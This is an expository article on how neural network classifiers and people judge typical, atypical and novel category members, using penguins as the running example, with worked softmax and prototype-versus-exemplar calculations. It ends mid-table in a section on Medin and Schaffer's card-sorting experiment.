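# Typicality and Prototype Effects in How Neural Networks Label Atypical and Novel Category Members

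## What it means for a category member to be atypical or novel to a network

Suppose a team builds an image classifier, a program that gives each photograph one label from a fixed list, and all its training photographs of birds show songbirds, hawks or ducks. The program is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, and training adjusts the numbers in those steps until the program labels the training photographs correctly. Then someone gives it a photograph of a penguin. Whoever put "bird" on the list surely meant it to cover penguins, but this animal stands upright and has flippers, and no training photograph labeled "bird" looks much like it.

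Penguins are a subclass of birds that people rate as poor examples of the category, which makes a penguin an atypical bird. A penguin is also novel to this network because the training photographs contained no penguins. Writers on the subject often use one word for both atypicality, which is based here on people's ratings, and novelty, which depends on the training set.

Researchers who study typicality in neural networks ask three questions about atypical and novel category members. The first is whether the network's score for "bird" rises and falls with people's judgements of how good an example the pictured bird is. The second is whether the network applies the label to a subclass missing from the training data because its members resemble songbirds, hawks and ducks, or because training produced something that covers birds in general. The third is how much probability the network assigns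 to the wrong answer when it mislabels a penguin. The answers to all three depend on how the classifier computes its scores.

### From pixels to confidence

The earlier layers of an image classifier convert a picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and only the last layer connects those features to labels. The list has 2,048 entries in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 1,280 in the smaller MobileNetV2. These numbers can be used as coordinates, which give each picture a position in a feature space, so the distance between any two pictures can be measured.

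Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared 100 images each of cats, dogs and cars. In both networks' feature spaces, images of the same kind lay closer together than images of different kinds, and cats and dogs lay closer to each other than either did to cars. This is a weak test of whether distance in feature space is meaningful, because the three categories are easy and all were familiar from training. Features were far less consistent across images of rangoli (South Asian decorative floor patterns), a category missing from the training labels. Still, the cat, dog and car result gives similarity for a given network a measurable meaning.

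The last layer turns features into logits, one raw score for each label. Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, set out the arithmetic for OverFeat, an early network with 4,096 features and 1,000 labels. Each label $j$ has its own set of weights. The network multiplies every feature $x_i$ by the matching weight $w_{ij}$ and adds up the products:

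$$y_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\,x_i$$

A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant $e$ to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and divides by the total:

$$z_j = \frac{e^{y_j}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}$$

Training increases the log probability of the correct label, summed over the training images (1.2 million for OverFeat). After training, the network's answer is the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. *Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues, 2023) defines confidence the same way.

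This example uses invented numbers to show the steps. A network with only three labels produces the following logits for a robin and a penguin.

| Label | Robin: logit | Robin: probability | Penguin: logit | Penguin: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 8 | 0.997 | 2 | 0.245 |
| seal | 2 | 0.002 | 3 | 0.665 |
| fish | 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.090 |

For the penguin, the powers of $e$ are about 7.39, 20.09 and 2.72, which add up to 30.19. The network therefore labels the penguin a seal, with a confidence of 20.09 / 30.19, or about 0.665.

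### Where the probability goes

The three probabilities add up to one for any picture, because softmax divides each power of $e$ by the sum of all three. If we subtract 5 from each of the penguin's logits, they become −3, −2 and −4. Each power of $e$ shrinks by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the confidence in "seal" is still 0.665. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a picture with weak evidence for every label can get the same confidence as one with strong evidence for several.

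The probability of a label also depends on which other labels are in the list. If "seal" is removed and the other two logits stay the same, the probability of "bird" for the same picture rises from 0.245 to 0.731. Confidence can never fall below one third with three labels, but it can fall to one in a thousand with a thousand labels. A network with a long list can therefore register doubt by spreading its probability thinly, but it has no output for "none of these". *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) explicitly writes the softmax output as the probability of a label given that the input belongs to one of the known classes.

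Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, described a case where that condition fails. Their network, trained on the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, labelled a photograph of rocks "baseball". ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs and the standard training set for image classifiers. Ponde and colleagues found the same behaviour more than a decade later, when their networks assigned images of rangoli and images taken through a microscope to many unrelated ImageNet labels.

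Engineers can replace or modify softmax. A sigmoid output scores each label separately, so all the scores can be low at once, and *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) recommends it for this reason. Bendale and Boult's OpenMax adds an "unknown" option to softmax. It averages the logits of each class's correctly labelled training images, measures how far a new image's logits lie from that average, and moves probability to "unknown" when the distance is unusually large.

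Neither repair ensures a correct label for the penguin. "Unknown" is the right answer for a rock because ImageNet's list has no correct label for it, but the list does have one for the penguin. If the penguin's features lie far from those of songbirds, hawks and ducks, a method that rejects distant inputs may well call it "unknown". That is also a mistake, though probably a less harmful one than "seal".

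Language models end in the same calculation, with the words of a vocabulary in place of labels. In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) measured how strongly a model associates robins with birds by giving it the text "A robin is a" and recording the probability of "bird" as the next word. A vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text, can classify a picture by matching it against the names of the labels. Showing that a subclass was absent from training is much harder for these systems, because searching a large part of the web for penguins is much harder than searching a list of ImageNet classes.

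### Atypical, rare, novel and ambiguous members

A network can mislabel a penguin for several reasons, and calling it "an unusual bird" does not distinguish between them. People may find penguins unusual, the training set may contain few or no penguins, or the picture could reasonably carry two labels. Each of these can occur without the others, and real datasets contain examples.

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) reverses the opening example. The benchmark groups ImageNet's narrow classes under broader labels, then randomly splits each label's subclasses between training and testing. In one task, the training half of "bird" consists of ten subclasses of roughly equal size, including king penguins, while geese and hens are in the test half. Raters in the 1970s, whose judgements Misra and colleagues reuse, considered penguins and emus much worse examples of birds than robins and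 canaries. So about a tenth of the network's "bird" training photographs come from a subclass that people find atypical but that is neither rare nor novel to the network. The penguin photographs aren't ambiguous either, because nobody hesitates between "bird" and another label.

The same benchmark also has a novel member that is probably typical. For the label "ball", one task trains a network on volleyballs and punching bags and tests it on ping-pong balls and soccer balls. No one collected typicality ratings for this task, but people probably wouldn't rate a soccer ball as a poor example of a ball. They might well give a low rating to the punching bag, which makes up half of the training data.

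It is harder to document category members that are rare in the training data but not atypical, because researchers seldom count how often each variety appears. Pillows may be an example. In a study by Lake and colleagues, people rated rectangular bed pillows as more typical than decorative couch pillows, while OverFeat scored them the other way around. The researchers tentatively attributed this to a shortage of bed pillows in ImageNet's training photographs. If so, bed pillows are excellent examples of the category to people but rare in the network's training data. The network has still had at least some chance to fit its weights to them, which it has not had with a novel subclass.

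A typical object can be hard to label when the labels themselves are ambiguous. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", each with about 1,300 training photographs, but *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) points out that their dictionary definitions overlap. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a vision-language model, on ImageNet's "laptop" photographs, and it labelled 35.8% of them "laptop" and 44.6% "notebook". The photographs show ordinary laptops, which are plentiful in training, so the difficulty comes entirely from the list of labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) had already listed this pair among ImageNet's essentially duplicate classes, along with "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Beyer and colleagues also found ambiguity in pictures that show several objects. More than three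 quarters of the "desktop computer" images also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which have their own labels.

The usual way of defining novelty, by class name, can count familiar-looking objects as novel. In one BREEDS task, a network learns the category "digital computer" from laptops and desktop computers and is tested on notebooks and hand-held computers. The notebook counts as a novel subclass because its class name is new, even though notebooks look like the laptops in the training data.

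Ambiguity and atypicality affect human answers differently. The CIFAR-10H dataset records how people's labels for each of 10,000 small test photographs are spread across the possible categories, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) uses that spread to compute an uncertainty score for each image. A clear photograph of a penguin should score near zero because people agree that it shows a bird, even though they rate it a poor example of one.

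Published terminology does not always respect these differences. Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduce atypicality with the penguin as their example, in the sense of human judgement, but the quantity they define concerns the training data:

$$a(x) = -\max_y \log P(X = x \mid Y = y)$$

An input $x$ is atypical under this definition if it is improbable even for the label whose training pictures make it most probable. The king penguins in the BREEDS task should therefore count as fairly typical, since the training set contains many of them. But the estimate fits a single bell-shaped distribution to each label in feature space, so a subclass far from the centre of its label's distribution could come out as atypical however many photographs of it the training set held.

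Their framework separates two kinds of low confidence that a softmax output alone doesn't distinguish. One of their examples is a picture that could be labeled either a hog or a comic book. The network was trained on many similar pictures, and a low probability correctly reflects that two labels fit. Another example shows a hog folded from paper. The training data contained nothing similar, so a low probability reflects a lack of relevant examples.

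"Novel" also has no fixed meaning. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) uses it for any input that was very unlikely to appear as a training example, which includes odd pictures of familiar categories. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes one such picture, a digit 5 so oddly shaped that the network classified it as a 0. The network had learned the digit 5, and the nearest training images outside the predicted class were 5s. A penguin is a harder case for a network that has no penguins to compare it with.

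### The category that the label was meant to cover

Calling "seal" the wrong label for a penguin relies on something outside the training data. The intended category is everything that the people who chose the label meant it to cover, and the photographs are only a sample of it. Many different rules can fit that sample. For example, "has feathers and a beak" and "looks like a songbird, a hawk or a duck" both label every songbird, hawk and duck correctly. The usual test on photographs held out from training cannot distinguish these two rules, and neither can more pictures of the same kinds, because the rules give different answers for a penguin and none of the photographs show one.

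Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore separate them by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It scored well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance when the positions changed, so it had learned position. People expect the answer to be shape, but Geirhos and colleagues stress that the network could not have inferred this from the training images, which fit all three rules equally well.

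*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports the same problem at full scale in fields including medical imaging and language processing. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training setting. These models can behave very differently when people use them in other settings. They could differ on the penguin, and good results on hawks and ducks give the team little evidence of which model it has.

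ImageNet gives reasons to doubt that a sample of photographs shows what its label was meant to cover. According to Kisel and colleagues, the training photographs for "canoe" show mostly canoes, with many kayaks and other boats mixed in, while the photographs for checking the trained network show only kayaks. A network that had learned to distinguish canoes from kayaks would fail on every one of them, and we can't tell from the pictures whether the label was meant to include kayaks. The class "sunglass" is defined as a convex lens that focuses sunlight to start a fire, but its photographs show sunglasses, so a network could not learn the defined meaning from them.

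The intended category also determines what counts as a novel member. Bendale and Boult noted that their method may fail to reject a kind of shark the network has never seen, because its scores are too similar to those of the sharks it knows. This was a limitation for them because ImageNet labels sharks by species, so a new species belongs to no category on the list. If the label had been "shark", accepting the same animal would have been correct.

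## How people judge typicality and membership

Membership is whether something belongs to a category, such as whether a penguin is a bird, and typicality is how good an example of the category it is. Psychologists began measuring typicality in the early 1970s and soon disagreed about whether a low typicality rating means that an item only partly belongs to its category.

### Rosch's ratings

The best-known ratings come from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975). Rosch asked people how good an example each item was of its category, using ten categories of common things, including birds, fruit, furniture and tools. According to Misra and colleagues, 209 native English speakers rated 565 items on a scale from 1 (most typical) to 7 (least typical). They rated chairs and sofas as typical furniture and clocks and vases as atypical. Raters agree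 well with one another on this task, and ratings that other researchers collected later correlate highly with Rosch's.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, print instructions close to the ones Rosch used. Raters first imagined a true red and then an orangish red, which they might still call red although it is a worse example. They read that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese less so, and that this has nothing to do with which dog they would rather own. On the rating scale, a 7 meant that the item fitted their idea of the category very poorly "or is not a member at all". Someone who thinks a telephone is bad furniture and someone who thinks it isn't furniture would therefore both rate it 7. This doesn't affect comparisons such as robin with sparrow, but it makes ratings at the poor-fit end of the scale ill-suited to studying how typicality differs from membership.

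### Family resemblance

Rosch and Mervis wanted to know where the ratings come from. They drew on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's suggestion that the things a word covers may have no single feature in common, and may resemble one another like members of a family, each sharing some features with some of the others. In their main experiment, 400 psychology students each read the names of six things, one from each of six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing), and had a minute and a half per name to list the thing's attributes. Each category had 20 items, ranging from good examples to bad ones, and 20 students described each item. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false and credited items with attributes that plainly applied but that nobody had listed for them.

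Each attribute $a$ got a score $n_a$, the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20. The family resemblance of an item $i$ is the sum of the scores of its attributes $A_i$:

$$F(i) = \sum_{a \in A_i} n_a$$

Rosch and Mervis scored each item by counting how many items in its category had each of its attributes, then adding the counts. In an invented example, an item whose three attributes occur in 15, 12 and 4 items scores 31, and one whose attributes occur in 3, 2 and 1 items scores 6. They ranked the 20 items in each category by this score and by typicality. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean the same order. Using the logarithm of each count, which reduces the extra weight given to very common attributes, hardly changed the result.

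Four of the six categories had only one attribute that all 20 items shared, and the other two had none. "You eat it" applied to every fruit, but it also applies to many other things. The most typical items had much more in common. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared 2. For clothing, the counts were 21 and 0. Rosch and Mervis thought people may insist that all members of a category share something, even when they can't name it, because the category's name brings the most typical members to mind.

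Items with higher family resemblance scores also lie closer to the centre of their category when similarity is mapped as distance. For five of the categories, 15 people each rated the similarity of every pair of items, and a scaling program placed similar items close together. The correlations between family resemblance and closeness to the centre ranged from 0.89 to 0.95. The resulting map is the human counterpart of a network's feature space, except that its distances come from people's similarity judgements.

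Typical items also resemble other categories less. When another 400 students listed three categories for each item, the intended category dominated their answers more for typical items than for atypical ones (correlations of 0.67 to 0.83).

These item lists include telephones as furniture, olives as fruit and feet as weapons, so a low family resemblance score may partly reflect that many people would leave the item out of the category altogether. A further experiment with pictures mostly avoids this problem. For each of six narrower categories (car, truck, airplane, chair, table and lamp), two judges picked 15 pictures, ranging from the best example they could find to the worst that anyone would still clearly call by the category's name. Thirty-two people rated how typical the pictures were, and 150 others listed the attributes of the objects in them. Family resemblance again correlated with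 the ratings, from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars. Typicality therefore varied even among objects that the judges considered clear members.

People learned natural categories long before the experiment, so a correlation in those categories can't establish that shared attributes cause the ratings. Rosch and Mervis therefore also built artificial categories out of letter strings, which let them control how many letters each string shared with the rest. People learned strings with more family resemblance more easily, identified them faster afterwards, and rated them as better examples.

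### What the ratings predict

Typicality is worth testing for in networks because it predicts several things people do besides rating typicality when asked. Misra and colleagues summarise older experiments in which people confirmed a sentence such as "a robin is a bird" faster when the bird was typical, and learned new categories faster from typical members. Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, add that people are quicker to give the category name for a picture of a typical member.

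Typicality also affects what people infer. Osherson and colleagues (1990) gave people arguments about properties they knew nothing about, such as having sesamoid bones. People found "robins have this property, so all birds do" more convincing than the same argument from penguins. Neither argument is logically valid, so the difference must come from how well people think each bird represents the rest.

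When asked to list members of a category such as birds, people also tend to name typical ones first, and more people name them. Some researchers use this as a second measure of typicality. Vemuri and colleagues use a newer dataset in which 250 people had 30 seconds per category to list members of 70 categories, and an item's typicality is the share of people who named it. This measure agrees fairly well with typicality ratings, but the two aren't interchangeable. People name an item somewhat more often when its name is common in the language, while ratings don't seem to rise with how common the name is. A language model could therefore match the naming data partly because common words appear often in the text it learns from.

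### Ideals and frequency

On the family resemblance account, a member's typicality depends on what the other members of its category are like. Lawrence Barsalou argued in 1985 that typicality also depends on two factors he called ideals and frequency of instantiation.

An ideal is a property that would best serve a category's purpose, whether or not many members have it. Ideals are clearest in categories that people put together for a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet. In that example, from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ad Hoc Categories*, the ideal is zero calories. Few foods, if any, reach it, but a food counts as a better example the closer it gets. According to the same entry, later studies found that ideals also affect typicality in ordinary categories. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, cites Barsalou's finding that how well a vehicle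 or weapon did its job contributed to its typicality.

Frequency of instantiation is how often a person has encountered something as a member of a particular category, not just how often they have encountered it. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* points out that people may see rugs and tables every day, but only the table is typical furniture. Perhaps people seldom encounter rugs as furniture. Familiarity itself also has some effect, since people tend to rate things they don't know well as less typical.

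For an image classifier, the closest equivalent of frequency of instantiation is the number of training photographs with the label, and family resemblance has a rough equivalent in feature space. Ideals are harder to match to an equivalent, because a network can learn how well a weapon works from a photograph only if its effectiveness is visible in its shape. A network could therefore learn everything its photographs show about a category and still rank the members differently from people.

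### Disagreement at the border

People rate a penguin as less typical than a robin. Concluding from this that a penguin is a bird to a lesser degree assumes that the ratings measure degree of membership. Two experiments that examined membership more directly support different conclusions.

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students to judge category membership. The students answered yes or no to 540 pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", twice, a few weeks apart. A separate group of 24 rated the pairs for typicality. The first group agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't, and gave the same answers both times. They disagreed with each other about bookends and other items of middling typicality, and often changed their own answers between sessions. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries.

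The second session shows that some people were unsure about membership, rather than just using words differently. If 60% of people call chess a sport, to use Hampton's example, each person might have a firm view and those views might simply differ. But people who change their answer within weeks don't have a firm view. Hampton notes that people disagreed with each other more than with themselves, so both explanations are partly right. The results give some support for inferring membership from typicality ratings, because people were unsure about the items with middling ratings. They give no support for this inference among clear members, because people agreed that these items belonged even though they rated some higher than others.

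Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested categories with exact membership. A whole number is either odd or not, and nobody who knows the definition thinks one odd number is odder than another. Yet people rated some odd numbers as better examples of "odd number" than others. Similarly, educated adults consider 400 a better example of an even number than 798. People also respond faster to better examples in exact categories, as they do in ordinary ones.

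If graded ratings and faster responses appear even where membership has no degrees, then finding them for birds or furniture cannot establish that membership has degrees there. Nor does it establish that membership is all-or-none. The doubts about whether bookends are furniture remain, because McCloskey and Glucksberg found them in yes-or-no decisions, not ratings. People asked to grade odd numbers may also fall back on something like familiarity, in which case the same scale measures one thing for numbers and another for birds.

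### Hampton's reply

James Hampton has defended the view that people judge both typicality and membership by similarity to a prototype, a summary of the category. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998), he excludes concepts such as "rectangle" and "prime number" from the theory because their defining properties are stipulated or deduced. This seems fair, though it means that the theory needs separate evidence for each natural category.

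Hampton (2007) addresses a harder objection. Osherson and Smith (1997) argued that a robin and a penguin are both indisputably birds, so both have a degree of membership of 1, but they differ in typicality. They concluded that two different psychological processes must produce the two judgements. Hampton replied that one quantity can produce both. For example, a teacher can decide pass or fail on the same basis as the finer grades, and two students who both pass may still have very different grades.

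He makes this precise with a threshold. Let $S$ be an item's similarity to the concept. Below a lower limit $S_L$ nobody accepts the item, above an upper limit $S_H$ everybody does, and $S_T$ lies halfway between. Membership $M$ then follows an S-shaped curve:

$$M = \begin{cases} 0 & S \le S_L \\ 2\left(\dfrac{S - S_L}{S_H - S_L}\right)^2 & S_L < S \le S_T \\ 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{S_H - S}{S_H - S_L}\right)^2 & S_T < S < S_H \\ 1 & S \ge S_H \end{cases}$$

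Typicality rises with $S$ throughout. Suppose the limits for "bird" are 2 and 6, a robin's similarity is 9 and a penguin's is 7 (the numbers are invented). Both have a membership of exactly 1, but the robin is more typical. A creature at 5 would have a membership of 0.875 and one at 3 would have 0.125, and these are the cases people should disagree about.

Kamp and Partee (1995) had offered a different account of borderline cases. They proposed that an item's degree of membership is the proportion of acceptable ways of drawing a sharp line that would put the item inside the category. This has the logical advantage that "it is a fruit and it is not a fruit" is false wherever the line falls, whereas simpler theories of graded truth can make it half true. Hampton objects that the account needs a way to determine which lines are acceptable. The order of heights does this for "tall", but "fruit"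 needs some other basis for ranking tomatoes above pumpkins, and he sees no candidate except similarity, which Kamp and Partee wanted to do without.

The 1998 paper tests the threshold idea on McCloskey and Glucksberg's own data, using 482 items in 17 categories. Hampton used each item's typicality to predict the share of people who would accept it as a category member, and his predictions had a correlation of about 0.93 with the actual shares. Items that everyone accepts or rejects inflate the correlation, but it was still 0.85 for the 324 items that between 5% and 95% of people accepted. Within this range, it was 0.98 for birds, after an adjustment that straightens the curve, but only 0.68 for fish.

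Typicality did not predict membership judgments equally well for every item. Whales, porpoises and seals got fewer votes as fish than their typicality predicted, and tomatoes and olives got more votes as fruit. People seem to give looks more weight when they rate an animal's typicality than when they classify it. They also accepted stoves and refrigerators as furniture less often than expected, perhaps because "appliance" suits them better. Hampton can explain these cases by assuming that people weigh features differently in the two tasks, but he acknowledges the complaint that a theory with adjustable weights can fit almost any result. His data support a strong link between typicality and membership but don't show that a single similarity score determines both.

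### Where people are sure and where they hesitate

In the same paper, Hampton asked 20 students to sort the items more finely, as clearly members, members only technically speaking, technically not members, or clearly not members. The table gives the average percentage of each answer per item.

| Category | Clearly a member | Only technically a member | Technically not a member | Clearly not a member |
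|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 71 | 3 | 5 | 21 |
| Insect | 59 | 2 | 9 | 31 |
| Fish | 23 | 9 | 19 | 50 |
| Furniture | 25 | 11 | 11 | 54 |
| Vehicle | 41 | 25 | 5 | 29 |
| All 17 categories | 48 | 10 | 10 | 32 |

Students hedged only 8% of their answers about birds, compared with 28% for fish and 30% for vehicles. These differences depend partly on which items were listed, since adding more whales and seals to the fish list would produce more hedging. But students also hedged about real fish. Some said that sharks, stingrays and seahorses were fish only technically speaking, while others said that they were technically not fish, so the hedges seem to reflect uncertainty more than expert knowledge.

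Doubts about man-made things often arise instead because two categories have no clear boundary between them. The psychologist Malt gives the example of a television, which could be furniture or an electrical appliance. A yes-or-no question about each category lets people put it in both, which softmax does not allow.

People also make clear mistakes about membership, even in categories with exact definitions. Educated adults are more likely to accept an equilateral triangle as a triangle than a scalene one, whose sides all differ in length, although both satisfy the definition. Typicality can therefore influence judgements of membership that should depend only on the definition.

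People rate the penguin as a poor example of a bird but still say that it is one. Hampton describes the answers for both robins and penguins as "almost universally positive". Rosch and Mervis's pictures and the flat top of Hampton's curve are good evidence that typicality varies among undisputed members. There is less evidence that people are sure about the penguin. McCloskey and Glucksberg measured agreement and consistency, which are signs of certainty rather than people's own reports of it, and the "clearly a member" answers for birds come from 20 students.

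A network that behaved like these people would rate a penguin as a less typical bird than a robin but still label it a bird with a probability close to one. People disagree about the category membership of bookends and seahorses, so a network that put 99% on either answer would be more certain than the people whose categories it was meant to learn.

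## Prototype and exemplar models of labelling

Hampton's account of membership starts with a numerical measure of an item's similarity to a concept. Psychologists disagree about what people compare the item with when they judge this similarity. In a prototype model, people compare it with a summary of the category, usually the average of its known members. In an exemplar model, they compare it with each remembered member separately. A decision-bound model instead labels the item by which side of a boundary it falls on. All three models work on any list of features, so researchers can apply them to a neural network's feature space as well as to a map of people's similarity judgements.

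### From distance to a label

Prototype and exemplar models both start by converting distance into similarity. The usual conversion comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who proposed in 1987 that people's tendency to treat two things alike falls exponentially with the distance between them. For an item $x$ and a stored point $m$ at a distance $d(x,m)$, the similarity is

$$s(x,m) = e^{-d(x,m)}$$

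Similarity falls exponentially with distance, from 1 for identical items to 0.37 at one unit and below 0.01 at five units, so one close neighbour can outweigh dozens of distant ones. The same curve appears when people have not been taught the categories. In *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, the chance that people put two objects in the same category fell exponentially as the objects became less alike.

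The prototype model stores one point for each category $C$, the average $\mu_C$ of its known members. The item's score for the category is its similarity to that point:

$$S(x,C) = e^{-d(x,\mu_C)}$$

The exemplar model keeps every known member and adds up the item's similarities to all of them. The standard version is the generalized context model, which Robert Nosofsky published in 1986:

$$S(x,C) = \sum_{m \in C} e^{-\beta\, d(x,m)}, \qquad d(x,m) = \left[\sum_k w_k\, |x_k - m_k|^r\right]^{1/r}$$

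A large $\beta$ makes similarity fall so fast with distance that only the nearest member matters, while a $\beta$ near zero makes all members count equally. The weights $w_k$ are positive, sum to one, and represent how much a person attends to each feature. The distance is a weighted straight-line distance when $r = 2$ and a weighted sum of the differences on each feature when $r = 1$. Because the model adds similarities rather than averaging them, a category with more stored members has an advantage.

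Both models then need a rule that turns scores into answers. The Luce-Shepard choice rule makes the probability of each label proportional to its score, raised to a power $\gamma$:

$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{S(x,C_i)^{\gamma}}{\sum_j S(x,C_j)^{\gamma}}$$

A higher power $\gamma$ makes the answers more decisive. If two categories score 0.6 and 0.3, the first has a probability of 67% when $\gamma$ is 1 and 80% when it is 2.

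This is the same calculation as softmax. In the prototype model, the numerator is $e^{-\gamma d(x,\mu_{C_i})}$, so each label's logit is $-\gamma$ times the distance between the item and the label's prototype. The probability depends only on relative scores, so a penguin that scores 0.01 for "bird" and 0.0001 for everything else gets nearly the same probability of "bird" as a robin that scores 0.8. The score before the division is therefore a more natural measure of typicality than the probability after it. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explores summed similarity as an explanation of people's typicality judgements.

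A linear decision-bound model for two categories computes a single weighted sum:

$$g(x) = \sum_k w_k x_k + b$$

A linear decision-boundary model computes a score $g(x)$ for each item $x$. It gives one label if $g(x)$ is positive and the other if it is negative, and the size of $g(x)$ is proportional to the item's distance from the boundary. Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, point out that the last layer of a neural network classifier works more like this model than like a prototype or exemplar model. The layer learns weights that separate the labels, and those weights need not describe an average member of a category.

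Even so, a prototype model can draw exactly the same boundary. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks*, derive this for a model that uses squared straight-line distance. The comparison between two prototypes $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ is

$$\lVert x-\mu_B\rVert^2 - \lVert x-\mu_A\rVert^2 = 2(\mu_A-\mu_B)\cdot x + \lVert\mu_B\rVert^2 - \lVert\mu_A\rVert^2$$

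The squared length of $x$ appears in both distances and cancels, leaving a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The boundary is flat and lies halfway between the two prototypes. Someone who saw only the labels could not tell which of the two models produced them.

Models that assign the same labels can still differ in which items they score as most typical. A prototype model gives its highest score to an item at the category's average. A decision-bound model's score keeps rising as items move away from the boundary, so it scores extreme members higher than central ones. An exemplar model gives its highest scores where many stored members lie close together, which may be near the average or in several separate places.

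### Two penguins on one axis

An invented example shows when prototype and exemplar models give different labels. Suppose the feature space has one axis, running from songbird-like bodies to streamlined swimming ones. The stored birds are at 0, 1 and 2 (songbirds) and at 9 (a penguin), and the stored sea mammals are at 6, 6, 7 and 7. A new photograph, of a second penguin species, is at 8.8. Distance is the absolute difference between positions, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1.

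The bird prototype is the average of the four birds, 3, and the mammal prototype is the average of the sea mammals, 6.5. The new penguin lies 5.8 from the bird prototype and 2.3 from the mammal prototype, so its similarities are $e^{-5.8}$ = 0.0030 and $e^{-2.3}$ = 0.1003. The prototype model labels it a mammal with a probability of about 97%. It also mislabels the stored penguin as a mammal, with the same probability, because averaging has replaced the four birds with a single point where no bird lies.

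The exemplar model compares the new penguin with all eight animals. The three songbirds together contribute less than 0.002 to the score for "bird", but the stored penguin is only 0.2 away and contributes $e^{-0.2}$ = 0.819. The four mammals together contribute 0.452. The model labels the new penguin a bird, with a probability of about 64%.

| Stored birds | Model | Score for bird | Score for mammal | Label and probability |
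|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songbirds and one penguin | Prototype | 0.0030 | 0.1003 | mammal, 97% |
| Songbirds and one penguin | Exemplar | 0.8204 | 0.4522 | bird, 64% |
| Songbirds only | Prototype | 0.0004 | 0.1003 | mammal, 99.6% |
| Songbirds only | Exemplar | 0.0017 | 0.4522 | mammal, 99.6% |

Without the stored penguin, the exemplar model loses its advantage. The bird prototype moves to 1, the only birds stored in the exemplar model are songbirds, and both models label the new penguin a mammal with a probability of about 99.6%. Exemplars help with an atypical member only if a similar member was in the training data. For a novel subclass, whose members lie far from everything stored under the right label, storing every training item works no better than storing each category's average.

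Even with a stored penguin, the exemplar model's label depends on how steeply similarity falls with distance. If $\beta$ is 0.5 instead of 1, the four mammals at a moderate distance count for more, and the model labels the new penguin a mammal with a probability of 57%. If $\beta$ is 2, it labels the penguin a bird with a probability of 92%. A linear decision-bound model has no such setting. On a single axis it has one cut, which cannot put 0, 1, 2 and 9 on one side and 6 and 7 on the other.

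The models mislabel the novel penguin because of what the axis measures. Suppose a second feature recorded feathers, and a difference in feathers added $f$ to the distance. Birds have feathers and sea mammals don't, so the new penguin's similarity to every mammal would shrink by a factor of $e^{-f}$, while its similarity to the songbirds would stay the same. Without the feather feature and with no stored penguin, the mammals' score is about 270 times the birds' in the exemplar model and about 245 times in the prototype model, so an $f$ of 5.6 is just enough to make both models choose "bird". A feature space that gives enough weight to feathers can thus let either model label a novel member correctly.

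### The laboratory debate

The early evidence for prototypes came from experiments in which people learned made-up categories. Posner and Keele (1968) proposed that people who see members of a category form an impression of its central tendency, which they use to label new items. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) summarises the results that Posner and Keele and later researchers offered in support. People learned to sort dot patterns, schematic faces or other simple stimuli, then sorted new ones. They labelled the prototype, which they had never seen, almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they had trained on, and better than other new patterns. After several days, they had forgotten more about the training patterns than about the prototype.

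Medin and Schaffer argued that people could produce both results without storing an average. The unseen prototype usually resembles many training patterns at once, whereas, as Nosofsky and Johansen later put it, a given training pattern may be highly similar only to itself. The sum of many good matches can equal or exceed one perfect match. Forgetting has a similar explanation. If memories lose detail over time, stored patterns become easier to confuse with one another, which reduces accuracy more for a training pattern that depended on its own exact match. In Medin and Schaffer's example, accuracy starts at about 90% for both an old and a new pattern, then falls a few points more for the old one.

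To separate the two theories, they needed a category in which the item closer to the prototype had fewer close neighbours. In their second experiment, 32 people learned to sort nine cards into categories A and B. The cards showed geometric forms that varied in colour, shape, size and number, with two possible values for each. The table lists these four features in that order and codes each value as 1 or 0. A's members mostly have 1s and B's mostly have 0s, so the prototypes are 1111 and 0000.

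| Category | Card | Mean errors during learning |
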